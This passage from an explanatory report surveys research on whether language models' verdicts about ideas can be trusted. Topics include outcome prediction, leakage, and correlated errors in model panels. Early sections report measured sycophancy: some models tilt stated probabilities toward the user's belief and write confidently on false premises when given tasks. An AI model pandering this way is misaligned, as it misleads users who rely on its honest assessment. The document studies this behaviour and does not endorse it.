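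One can also design the measurement so that only unjustified movement counts. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, wrote 349 claims about the world, such as one on social media use and teenage anxiety, and generated 32 messages about each. Some messages implied that the user believed the claim and others that the user doubted it. The researchers picked claims on which a user was unlikely to know more than the model, and removed messages that contained new evidence. Two other models then estimated how probable the claim seemed to the user, v, and how probable the reply made it sound, c. For each claim, the researchers fitted the line

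log-odds of c = a + b × log-odds of v.

The constant a accounts for the claim's own plausibility, and b shows how far the reply follows the user. The Pander Score is the average of b, multiplied by 100. The researchers also calculated it for messages that assign a task, such as writing a report that takes the claim for granted. They kept only tasks where it clearly mattered whether the claim was true.

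| Model | Score in conversation | Score when given a task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

Suppose a doubter gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, a believer gives it 80%, and a model would tell a neutral user 50%. GLM-5.2's score of 28 means that it would tell the doubter about 40% and the believer about 60%. Claude Fable 5 would tell both of them 50%. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact scores, because the scores depend on which of two models wrote the messages. Every model scored 8 to 22 points higher in conversation with one writer's messages than with the other's.

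So some current models hardly follow the user at all in conversation, and new evidence cannot explain why the others do. A low score doesn't prove good judgement, since a model that ignored users entirely would score zero. In an earlier measure, BASIL, models state probabilities, and each change is compared with the change Bayes' rule requires. Botas and colleagues object that the probabilities a model states on request may not match the confidence it expresses in ordinary replies.

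All 18 models in the study followed the user more when given a task. Someone who asks a chatbot to write up their discovery as a paper will probably get confident prose that assumes the discovery is real, even from a model that would have questioned it in conversation. A model can still object while doing the task. When asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health statistic, Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected number, while Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggerated one.

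## Does a model's verdict predict how an idea turns out?

A model's verdict can be unaffected by the user's hopes and still be wrong about the idea. Most of the tests described so far compared the verdict with somebody else's opinion, usually a reviewer's. Some researchers have instead compared verdicts with the results of actual experiments, and these tests provide the strongest evidence in favour of model judgement.

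### Picking the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods from papers at large AI conferences. Each pair came from a single paper that had compared both methods on at least three benchmarks (standard tests), and the winner was the method that did better on more of them. A model read descriptions of the two methods, without the results, and predicted the winner. It answered twice, with the order swapped, and a pair counted as correct only if both answers were right.

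GPT-4.1 got 52% of 1,585 pairs right, even with a tool that searched earlier papers. After further training on 6,000 older pairs with known winners, it got 77%. The researchers also had five specialists judge each of 45 pairs on language processing. The specialists' majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). Choosing the best specialist for each topic after the fact gives 27 correct pairs, two fewer than the system.

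Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, which may be too harsh. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, point out that blind guessing scores only 25% under the swap rule, because the guess has to be right twice. Suppose a model keeps to its answer on 70 of 100 pairs and is right on 52 of those. It scores 52%, but if asked only once about each pair, it would be right 67% of the time, because it would also be right on half of the 30 pairs where its answer changes. A score of 52% would be close to chance only if the model never changed its answer.

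In its last test, the system judged unpublished ideas, so it could not have read their results. It was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%), but coin tosses would do at least as well about 8% of the time. Each pair compared a new idea with its baseline, the existing method it was meant to beat, so always choosing the baseline would have been right 67% of the time if the new idea had won in only a third of the pairs.

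### Smaller models and newer ones

Mule and colleagues built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on one benchmark. They trained a small open model on most of the pairs, and the table shows the model's accuracy under the swap rule.

| Model | Similar leaderboards | Leaderboards in other fields | Wen and colleagues' pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25% | 13% | 20% |
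| Qwen3-8B, trained to name the winner | 77% | 46% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first | 71% | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5, untrained for this task | 61% | 46% | |

A small model can learn the task, but most of its lead over GPT-5 disappears in fields such as speech synthesis. The version that reasons before judging did best on unfamiliar pairs, though its reasoning was often superficial. For example, it would call one idea better because it was "more recent" when neither description had a date.

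The strongest current models have some foresight without such training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models how 269 changes to machine learning programs would affect their scores. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction correctly for 82% of the changes and Kimi K3 for 69%. Three of the five models, including Kimi K3, had proposed the changes, half of them meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Going by the proposers' success rates, a reasonable baseline is about 74%, the accuracy of someone who could tell what each change was meant to do and predicted that it would work.

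The size of the effect was harder to predict. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions shared 49% of their variation with the real changes, and Kimi K3's shared only 13%. All five models underestimated large effects. Under a simple statistical model based on the bell curve, Claude Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea would bring on average 70% of the gain from the best idea available.

However, an idea can raise the score without being sound. In a competition to predict which requests for a free pizza would succeed, one proposed change added a column for whether the data named the giver. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted that this would raise the score enormously, but a named giver largely reveals that the request succeeded.

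Language models predict experimental results much better when they are given records of earlier experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, had Claude Opus 5 rank untested changes in five research settings, such as training a small language model. The average rank correlation with the real results was 0.51, rising to 0.77 when the prompt included earlier results from the same setting. In one setting, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, whereas adding the records at low effort increased it to 0.89.

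Outside machine learning, the evidence is weaker. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences with 14% to 26% accuracy, compared with about 20% for human experts. The models' confidence was also a poor indicator of which predictions were right.

### Predicting a score

A model might pick the better of two ideas without being able to predict either result accurately. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether models could predict the scores of 1,173 experiments that models and human experts had proposed while working on four unpublished research tasks. The model read the task, the planned experiment, and the earlier experiments from the same attempt with their scores. The researchers divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that attempt, so an error of 1 means the prediction was off by that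 average change.

Using the last score as the prediction gives an average error of 0.608, and using the best score so far gives 0.561. Even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.211, because the same experiment gives slightly different scores when repeated. Models have closed about half the gap between the last-score rule and this minimum, with an error near 0.41. Their error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and if the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030.

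That progress is slow compared with the main TasteVal result. In that test, a model designs experiments one at a time, sees each outcome, and tries to reach a good score with little computing. The best models' efficiency on it has doubled every three months since December 2025, and Claude Opus 5.5 now needs less than half as much computing as the best human expert. Models are therefore improving much faster at research where they can test their ideas than at predicting how a test will turn out.

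### Opinions before and after the work

For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers, who each carried out one idea and worked for an average of 103 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24 of the ideas, and human experts wrote the other 19. Human reviewers had scored the ideas from 1 to 10 beforehand, and a new group scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

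| | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure, although their final scores were not significantly lower than those of the human ideas. Scores before execution also hardly predicted scores afterwards. For the overall score, the correlation was −0.09 among the AI ideas and 0.16 among the human ones, though the samples were too small to rule out a moderate one.

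Reviewers of an untested idea often assumed it would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that the first group had overlooked. All of these reviewers were human, so the difficulty of judging untested ideas isn't limited to models.

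*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) ran a similar test on a model's opinions. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 200 research ideas, half of them after searching papers published before June 2023. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rated them all. Jiang then looked for similar papers published in the following 30 months and scored each idea by the citations and venue of its most successful match. The ideas based on a search scored 2.5 times as high as the others, but the judge rated the two groups almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas based on a search, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower on the citation and venue measure (a correlation of −0.29).

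Later citations are a rough standard because an original idea may match nothing for years, and this may partly explain the negative correlation. Llama's training data also ran to December 2023, so it may have included some of the papers that Llama's ideas supposedly anticipated. The judge was newer and could have been trained on many more of them, yet its overall ratings had no significant relation to the outcome.

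### A judge trained on outcomes and a chatbot

Wen and colleagues' training raised GPT-4.1's score from 52% to 77%. That training counted every wrong prediction as an error, however well the model could have defended it. Ordinary training, by contrast, teaches a chatbot to give replies that people prefer, and people comparing two replies about an untested idea don't know whether the idea will work.

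The most accurate version of their system gives no reasons. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to explain its answer before giving it, using its own explanations that had led to correct answers, accuracy fell to 48%. A chatbot's detailed explanation of why an idea should succeed is therefore poor evidence that the chatbot can predict the outcome.

The request also differs, because the trained system reads two descriptions in the same format, with no conversation and no user hoping for a particular answer. Its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. They tested the system on pairs with known winners, so they know its error rate on such pairs, but someone who asks a chatbot about a new theory has no such figure.

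### The ideas that models put forward

A model that suggests an idea is implicitly recommending it. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested these recommendations by having six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature published up to the end of 2025. They compared the proposals with papers that human researchers published in the same four areas between January and August 2026. For each paper, they checked whether any similar proposal shared its problem, motivation, approach or research plan, giving more weight to features that papers rarely share. The human level is the score the 2026 papers get when compared with one another.

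The models reached 18% of that level on average. They often identified the same problems as human researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Training on the 2026 papers doesn't seem to have helped, since models trained before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than later models did.

A proposal that matches no paper could still be an overlooked opportunity, so the researchers also asked experts to compare proposals and papers without knowing which was which. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success, and those that matched no paper did worst. Expected success is still an opinion about untested work. Some of the models were small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the strongest models may do better.

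### What 64% accuracy is worth

Suppose a researcher has two ideas, exactly one of which works, and each takes 100 hours to try. If the researcher tosses a coin to decide which to try first, it takes 150 hours on average to complete the one that works. A judge that picks the right idea 64% of the time reduces this to 136 hours. The saving is small for one researcher but adds up for a system that tests thousands of ideas.

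The judge's pick has a likelihood ratio of 0.64 / 0.36, or 1.8. If the researcher already has good reason to think the other idea has a 70% chance of being better, the judge's disagreement lowers that to 57%, so the researcher should still try it first.

A judge that picks the better of two ideas can't validate either one, because it picks a winner even when both are bad. If one idea in ten works, then in 100 random pairs, both ideas fail in 81, exactly one works in 18, and both work in one. A judge with 64% accuracy picks a working idea in 1 + 0.64 × 18 = 12.5 of those pairs, compared with 10 for a random choice. Even a perfect judge would pick one in only 19. Winning the comparison raises an idea's chance of working from 10% to 12.5%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. That is little better evidence than an approval under SoundnessBench's standard prompt.

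Several research systems use predictions to choose which experiments to run. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) added a judge that makes such predictions to a research agent, which then took about 15 hours to reach results that had previously taken it 24. The system in *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepts some predictions in place of real runs, but runs the program when its confidence in the prediction is low. Both systems can compare their choices with real results, which a person relying on a chatbot's approval usually doesn't do.

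### Results the model may already have read

Tests on past experiments can overstate how well a model predicts, because the model may reproduce a result from its training data instead of predicting it, a problem called leakage. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't work, because it can't reliably identify when it learned something. Testing only on events after the model's training cut-off is safer, but *OracleProto* (2026) cautions that the training data may still include information from after the developer's stated cut-off date.

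A common check for leakage compares a model's accuracy on events before and after its cut-off. Lower accuracy after the cut-off suggests leakage but doesn't prove it, because the model's legitimate knowledge also becomes outdated, which makes later events harder to predict (*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, 2026).

Search tools and the choice of questions can also reveal results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Reporters then write less about it, so questions based on later news will rarely concern it, and a forecaster can infer that the companies in the questions probably survived.

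The studies above differ in how well they guard against leakage. Wen and colleagues ensured that at least one idea in each test pair appeared after GPT-4.1's cut-off, and they limited the search tool to earlier papers. Mule and colleagues' main test is weaker, because its ideas come from the same years and leaderboards as the training data. Bansal and colleagues used old public competitions, so the models may have read about what worked. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret, which makes leakage unlikely.

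Published papers are also an unusual sample of ideas. Many failed ideas are never published, and a paper that introduces a method usually reports that it beat the older ones, so a judge could score well by always choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found their system about equally accurate whether the newer idea had won or lost. But both methods in each pair had been good enough to appear in a published comparison. Many of the ideas people bring to chatbots would never get that far, so the 77% accuracy may not carry over to them.

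*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) avoids leakage by hiding the outcomes of experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine until a model has made its prediction. Such a collection can also remove the bias towards successes only if it includes failed experiments.

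## How much is the agreement of several models worth?

A single model's approval was weak evidence in most of these tests. One possible remedy is to ask several models and trust an idea more when they agree. The mathematical case for this dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem. Suppose a group decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote, each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the members err independently. The majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows (in steps of two, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

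If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such judges, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

If members are right less than half the time, the theorem reverses and a larger group does worse. A lenient judge can be right more than half the time overall but less than half the time on unsound ideas. Under SoundnessBench's standard prompt, for example, the average model approved 91.8% of sound proposals and 74.0% of unsound ones. If nine such judges erred independently, a majority of them would approve nearly all the sound proposals and 94% of the unsound ones. Majority approval would have a likelihood ratio of 1.06, lower than the 1.24 for a single approval. Unanimous approval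 would have a ratio of about 7 (1.24 to the ninth power). A panel of lenient judges therefore needs a much stricter rule than a simple majority.

### What independence requires

Independent judges can agree very often, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that two judges depend on each other. Two people who each answer 5 out of 6 yes-or-no questions correctly must give the same answer at least two thirds of the time, because both are usually right.

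The philosopher Zach Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, defines two judges as independent if two conditions hold. If the claim is true, learning the first judge's answer should not change the probability of the second judge's answer. The same should hold if the claim is false. The second condition matters most for judges of ideas. If a model is more likely than usual to approve an unsound idea when another model has already approved it, the two are not independent.

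### Two judges and one unsound idea

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term false agreement for two models accepting the same false claim. Its frequency depends only on the two false-positive rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the error correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors have no linear relation and 1 if they always occur together:

P(both approve an unsound idea) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

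The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If two judges each approve 30% of unsound ideas, both approve an unsound idea with probability 0.09 + 0.21ρ. By the same formula, if each approves 90% of sound ideas, both approve a sound idea with probability 0.81 + 0.09ρ.

The table applies this to an idea that has a 10% chance of being sound before any model judges it, assuming the same correlation for sound and unsound ideas.

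| Error correlation | Both approve, if unsound | Both approve, if sound | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being sound after two approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 81.0% | 9.0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 13.2% | 82.8% | 6.3 | 41% |
| 0.4 | 17.4% | 84.6% | 4.9 | 35% |
| 0.6 | 21.6% | 86.4% | 4.0 | 31% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 90.0% | 3.0 | 25% |

Compared with a single approval, the second adds 25 percentage points if the errors are independent, but only 10 if their correlation is 0.4.

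Lowering each judge's false-positive rate often makes agreement more informative than lowering the correlation between judges does. In the example, halving the correlation from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the likelihood ratio from 4.9 to 6.3, while halving each judge's false-positive rate to 15% raises it to 11.5. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked 15 open-weight models whether claims from five datasets were true. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average. Independent errors would have produced 9.3 of those percentage points, and correlation added the other 4.0. Without the correction, the figure was 30.2%, so the tendency to answer yes raised it more than correlation did.

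If the first judge in the example approves an idea and the second rejects it, the two verdicts together lower the chance that the idea is sound from 10% to 4.5%, whatever the correlation between the judges, as long as it is below 1. Correlation makes disagreement rarer but not less informative. When the first judge approves an unsound idea, an independent second judge rejects it 70% of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.4 rejects it 42% of the time. Gemini's verdict on Allan Brooks's theory, which contradicted ChatGPT's, was therefore worth taking seriously even if the two models usually make the same mistakes.

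Measuring the correlation normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues detected some shared errors without this knowledge by giving both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, so if both models do this, they have accepted the same false claim. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims both models accepted were false, and this check exposed errors amounting to between 2% and 11%. It misses cases where both models consistently choose the false claim of the pair, because it can't distinguish them from agreement on the true one.

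### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority output counts as correct. Some engineers also proposed to reduce the work of testing by running two versions on many inputs and treating an output as correct whenever the versions agreed. Both ideas assume that programs written separately fail independently. Two experiments assumed this too and counted agreeing outputs as correct, so they could not have detected a shared error.

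Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

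Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' understanding of geometry. One condition required the program to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Because the surrounding code differed, this oversight made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but the first failed every time the second did. Programs from different universities also shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several with others.

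Knight and Leveson concluded only that calculations assuming independence could overstate the reliability of N-version programming. Their result concerned one small program, and it did not show that the method was useless. Some of its supporters still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

### The effective number of votes

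With more than two judges, it helps to express the loss as a number of votes. The formula comes from survey research, where interviewing ten neighbours reveals less about a country than interviewing ten people chosen at random. If each judge's error has variance v, the average of n independent judges has variance v/n. The average of k judges whose errors have a mean pairwise correlation φ has variance v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be as informative as the panel:

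effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With φ = 0.4, two judges count as 1.43 independent votes, five as 1.92 and a hundred as 2.46. Adding more judges never raises the total above 1/φ, which is 2.5 here, whereas the total for independent judges has no upper limit.

For two judges, this is close to the earlier calculation. One approval had a likelihood ratio of 3, and 3 to the power of 1.43 is 4.8, while the exact figure is 4.9. For larger panels, the match is less close, because φ describes only pairs and doesn't determine how often nine judges all err together.

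### Nine models with about two votes

Kohli applied this formula to a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models' main task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and the answer most of them gave counted as correct.

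The individual models were right on 64% to 72% of the items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model, Qwen3-32B, at 71.8%. Kohli also simulated votes in which the models made mistakes independently of one another, while each kept its own pattern of mistakes for easy, medium and hard items. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time.

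All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. On 29 of the 51, they chose the same wrong answer. Unanimity is therefore much less reassuring than it looks. The models agreed unanimously on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, while Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been right on 99.99%. Unanimity was still somewhat informative, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the other 681 items.

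The result was similar on three other sets of 1,000 items: the same task with different sentences, choosing which of two explanations fits a story better, and choosing which of two chatbot replies is better (RewardBench).

| Task | Effective votes | Panel right | Best single model right | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
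| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Chatbot replies (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Changing the request did not produce more varied errors. On the first task, rewording the request, reversing the order of the possible answers or adding randomness left the panel with 2.15 to 2.18 votes. Asking the models to reason before answering reduced the number of votes to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

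Most of the benefit came from the first few models. Panels of five were worth 1.96 votes on average, so the last four models added only 0.22 in total. For six of the nine models, removing that model alone made the panel more accurate. The largest gain, 1.3 percentage points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Comparing panels with the best single model is somewhat unfair to them, because nobody can tell which model is best without knowing the right answers. The nine models averaged 67.5% correct on the first task, so asking all nine would have gained an average of 4.5 points over picking one at random. Kohli makes a related point about Verga and colleagues (2024), who found panels helpful but compared them with the average judge.

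*SynthAVE* (2026) uses a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for products in online shops. Their errors have an average correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes, only slightly more than Kohli's nine models. Even so, the panel outperformed every individual judge. A panel with a low effective number of votes can therefore still be useful, but these 21 judges deserve about as much trust as two or three independent ones.

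If nine independent judges like those in the earlier example, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, all approved an idea, their combined ratio would be 3⁹, or nearly 20,000, and a 10% chance would rise to more than 99.9%. If their errors had Kohli's correlation of 0.39, the combined ratio would be about 17 under the beta-binomial, a common model of correlated votes, and the chance would rise to 66%.

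### Counting the votes differently

Some judges may be better than others, and some may merely repeat the rest, so Kohli tried three ways of giving their votes different weights. The first, the Dawid–Skene method, estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, without the correct answers. The second gives more weight to judges that were more accurate on other items. The third, borrowed from the theory of investment portfolios, gives less weight to judges whose errors resemble those of the others.

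| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by correlation | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

The first two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one. The third, weighting by correlation, closed 21% on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI. The second and third methods also need correct answers to set the weights, which someone with a new idea doesn't have.

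Kohli goes a little too far in concluding that the problem lies in the judges and not in how their votes are counted. Relying entirely on one judge is also a way of weighting votes, and on SNLI the best single model was 6.5 points more accurate than the majority, which is almost half of the 14-point gap. The tested methods did not find this weighting. But someone who can identify the best judge doesn't need the other eight, so this result gives little support to collecting more opinions.

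### People, ambiguous items and older models

Kohli also estimated how independent people are by drawing ten human labels at random for each item. On the three datasets with human labels, these simulated panels had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models. However, the comparison favours people because Kohli treated the answer most people gave as correct. A mistake that most people made would therefore not count as a shared error, and models that avoided it would all be marked wrong.

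The items were also unusually ambiguous, because Kohli drew a third of them from those on which people disagreed most. That third contained 36 of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong. On average, 35% of people chose the panel's wrong answer to those 51 items, so some of the "errors" were defensible readings. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel still had only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

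All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and Kohli describes the result as a snapshot. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes aren't necessarily independent. The tasks also differ considerably from judging a research proposal. The exact figure of two votes may therefore not apply to judgements of ideas. The formula can still be used once someone has measured the correlation on ideas whose quality is known.

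### What a dependent opinion can still add

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined the extreme case of worthless agreement, in which a person buys several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. He was discussing someone who is unsure when a train leaves and tries to check by picturing the timetable. The picture can't confirm the person's memory if the person can't test the picture itself.

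Opinions can be as redundant as copies of the same newspaper even without a common source. Barnett imagines a chicken whose sex is hard to tell. Millions of people judge by its walk that it is male, while one person judges by its head movements that it is female. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Even if the millions discovered their method separately and never met, their verdict counts only as much as the single dissenter's, because their agreement was predictable. Similarly, two models can be redundant even if neither has processed any of the other's output.

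Complete redundancy is rare, however, and the philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that opinions which depend on others can still add support. In one version of a case Barnett uses to discuss her argument, Chad checks Beth's answer in a logic exam before copying it. Suppose Beth is right 5 times out of 6, and Chad catches half of her mistakes and never changes a correct answer. If they agree, the probability that the answer is right rises from 83% to 91%. It would rise to 96% if he worked independently and were as reliable as Beth. Barnett accepts that Chad's agreement adds support, but says this is because he might have disagreed. If he had been certain to agree, his answer would have added nothing.

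The same reasoning applies when a user shows one model's favourable reply to a second model and asks whether it agrees. The second model's agreement has some value if it could have caught a real mistake, but almost none if it would have endorsed almost any well-written reply.

Two judges can sometimes disagree without the second adding any evidence, as another of Barnett's cases shows. Chad rolls a die, copies Beth's answer if it lands on one to five, and writes the opposite if it lands on six. He disagrees with her a sixth of the time, but for reasons unrelated to the question, so anyone who knows Beth's answer learns nothing from his. If Beth is right 5 times out of 6, the correlation between their errors is about 0.55. The formula for effective votes then gives 1.3 votes for the pair, although Chad's answer adds nothing to Beth's single vote. Likewise, two models that occasionally give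 different verdicts may differ only because their replies vary by chance.

Dependence can also make agreement more valuable. If Beth and Chad have complementary strengths and rarely get the same questions wrong, their errors are negatively correlated, and their agreement is stronger evidence than that of two independent students. If they never get the same question wrong, their agreement is proof that the answer is right. However, all 36 pairs of models that Kohli measured on the first task had positively correlated errors. The lowest correlation was 0.16, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout.

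## Do models share mistakes because they share training, or because some questions are hard?

All nine models on Kohli's panel tended to go wrong on the same items. They may have learned the same errors from the same text and from one another's answers, or some questions may be hard for almost any judge. If shared training is the cause, a second model with a different training history should make different mistakes, but it will help much less if the questions themselves are hard.

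Whether models share mistakes because of shared training or hard questions does not change how much evidence two approvals provide today. Suppose two judges have no connection, each is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and half of all questions are hard. Both are wrong on 1% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall. Each is wrong 30% of the time, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 9%. Difficulty alone produces an error correlation of 0.19, and anyone who can't tell whether their question is hard has to assume a 13% chance that both judges are wrong.

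### The same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The one run by the company Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers took only the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. On HELM the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

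The researchers then estimated how much each characteristic of a pair contributed. The first row of the table is for an average pair from different developers, and the other rows show how much each one added.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 40% | 60% |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
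| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Models of similar size also made more similar errors. On HELM, which covers the better-known commercial models, accuracy mattered several times as much as sharing a developer. The pattern for accuracy was the same on a task closer to judging ideas, in which 20 models rated how well a CV fitted a job description in 1,800 pairs.

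Models sold under different brand names can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 each missed about 3,000 of the HELM questions, or 22%, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the two models. Difficulty can't plausibly explain so close a match, so a customer who paid to consult both would have gained little from the second.

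*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) also found shared mistakes. It tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions, and models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure would be inflated if it includes questions only one model missed. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, but the vote beat the models' average score of 74.6% by almost ten points.

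They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group has the knowledge but voting can't extract it. That doesn't follow, because if fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

The strongest models in the Colombian test gave similar answers regardless of which company made them. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that competence matters more than training lineage. But they measured how often models gave the same answer, and any two accurate models agree often because both are usually right. The strongest models would therefore group together even if their errors had nothing in common.

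Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used a stricter comparison that accounts for models' biases in multiple-choice tests. Two models that both choose option D too rarely, for example, will sometimes pick the same wrong letter for that reason alone. Ding used 46 graduate-level science questions to calculate how often GPT-4.1 and each of three Claude models would be expected to agree given each model's biases.

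| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected from habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The result for Claude Opus 4.7 could be due to chance, and Ding calls the comparison exploratory. It shows that models from different developers can share confident errors, but it includes too few questions to show how often they do. On the shared errors, GPT-4.1 repeated its majority answer in about 85% of attempts and the Claude models in about 78%, so asking again would seldom have raised any doubt.

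### Judges that resemble the model they grade

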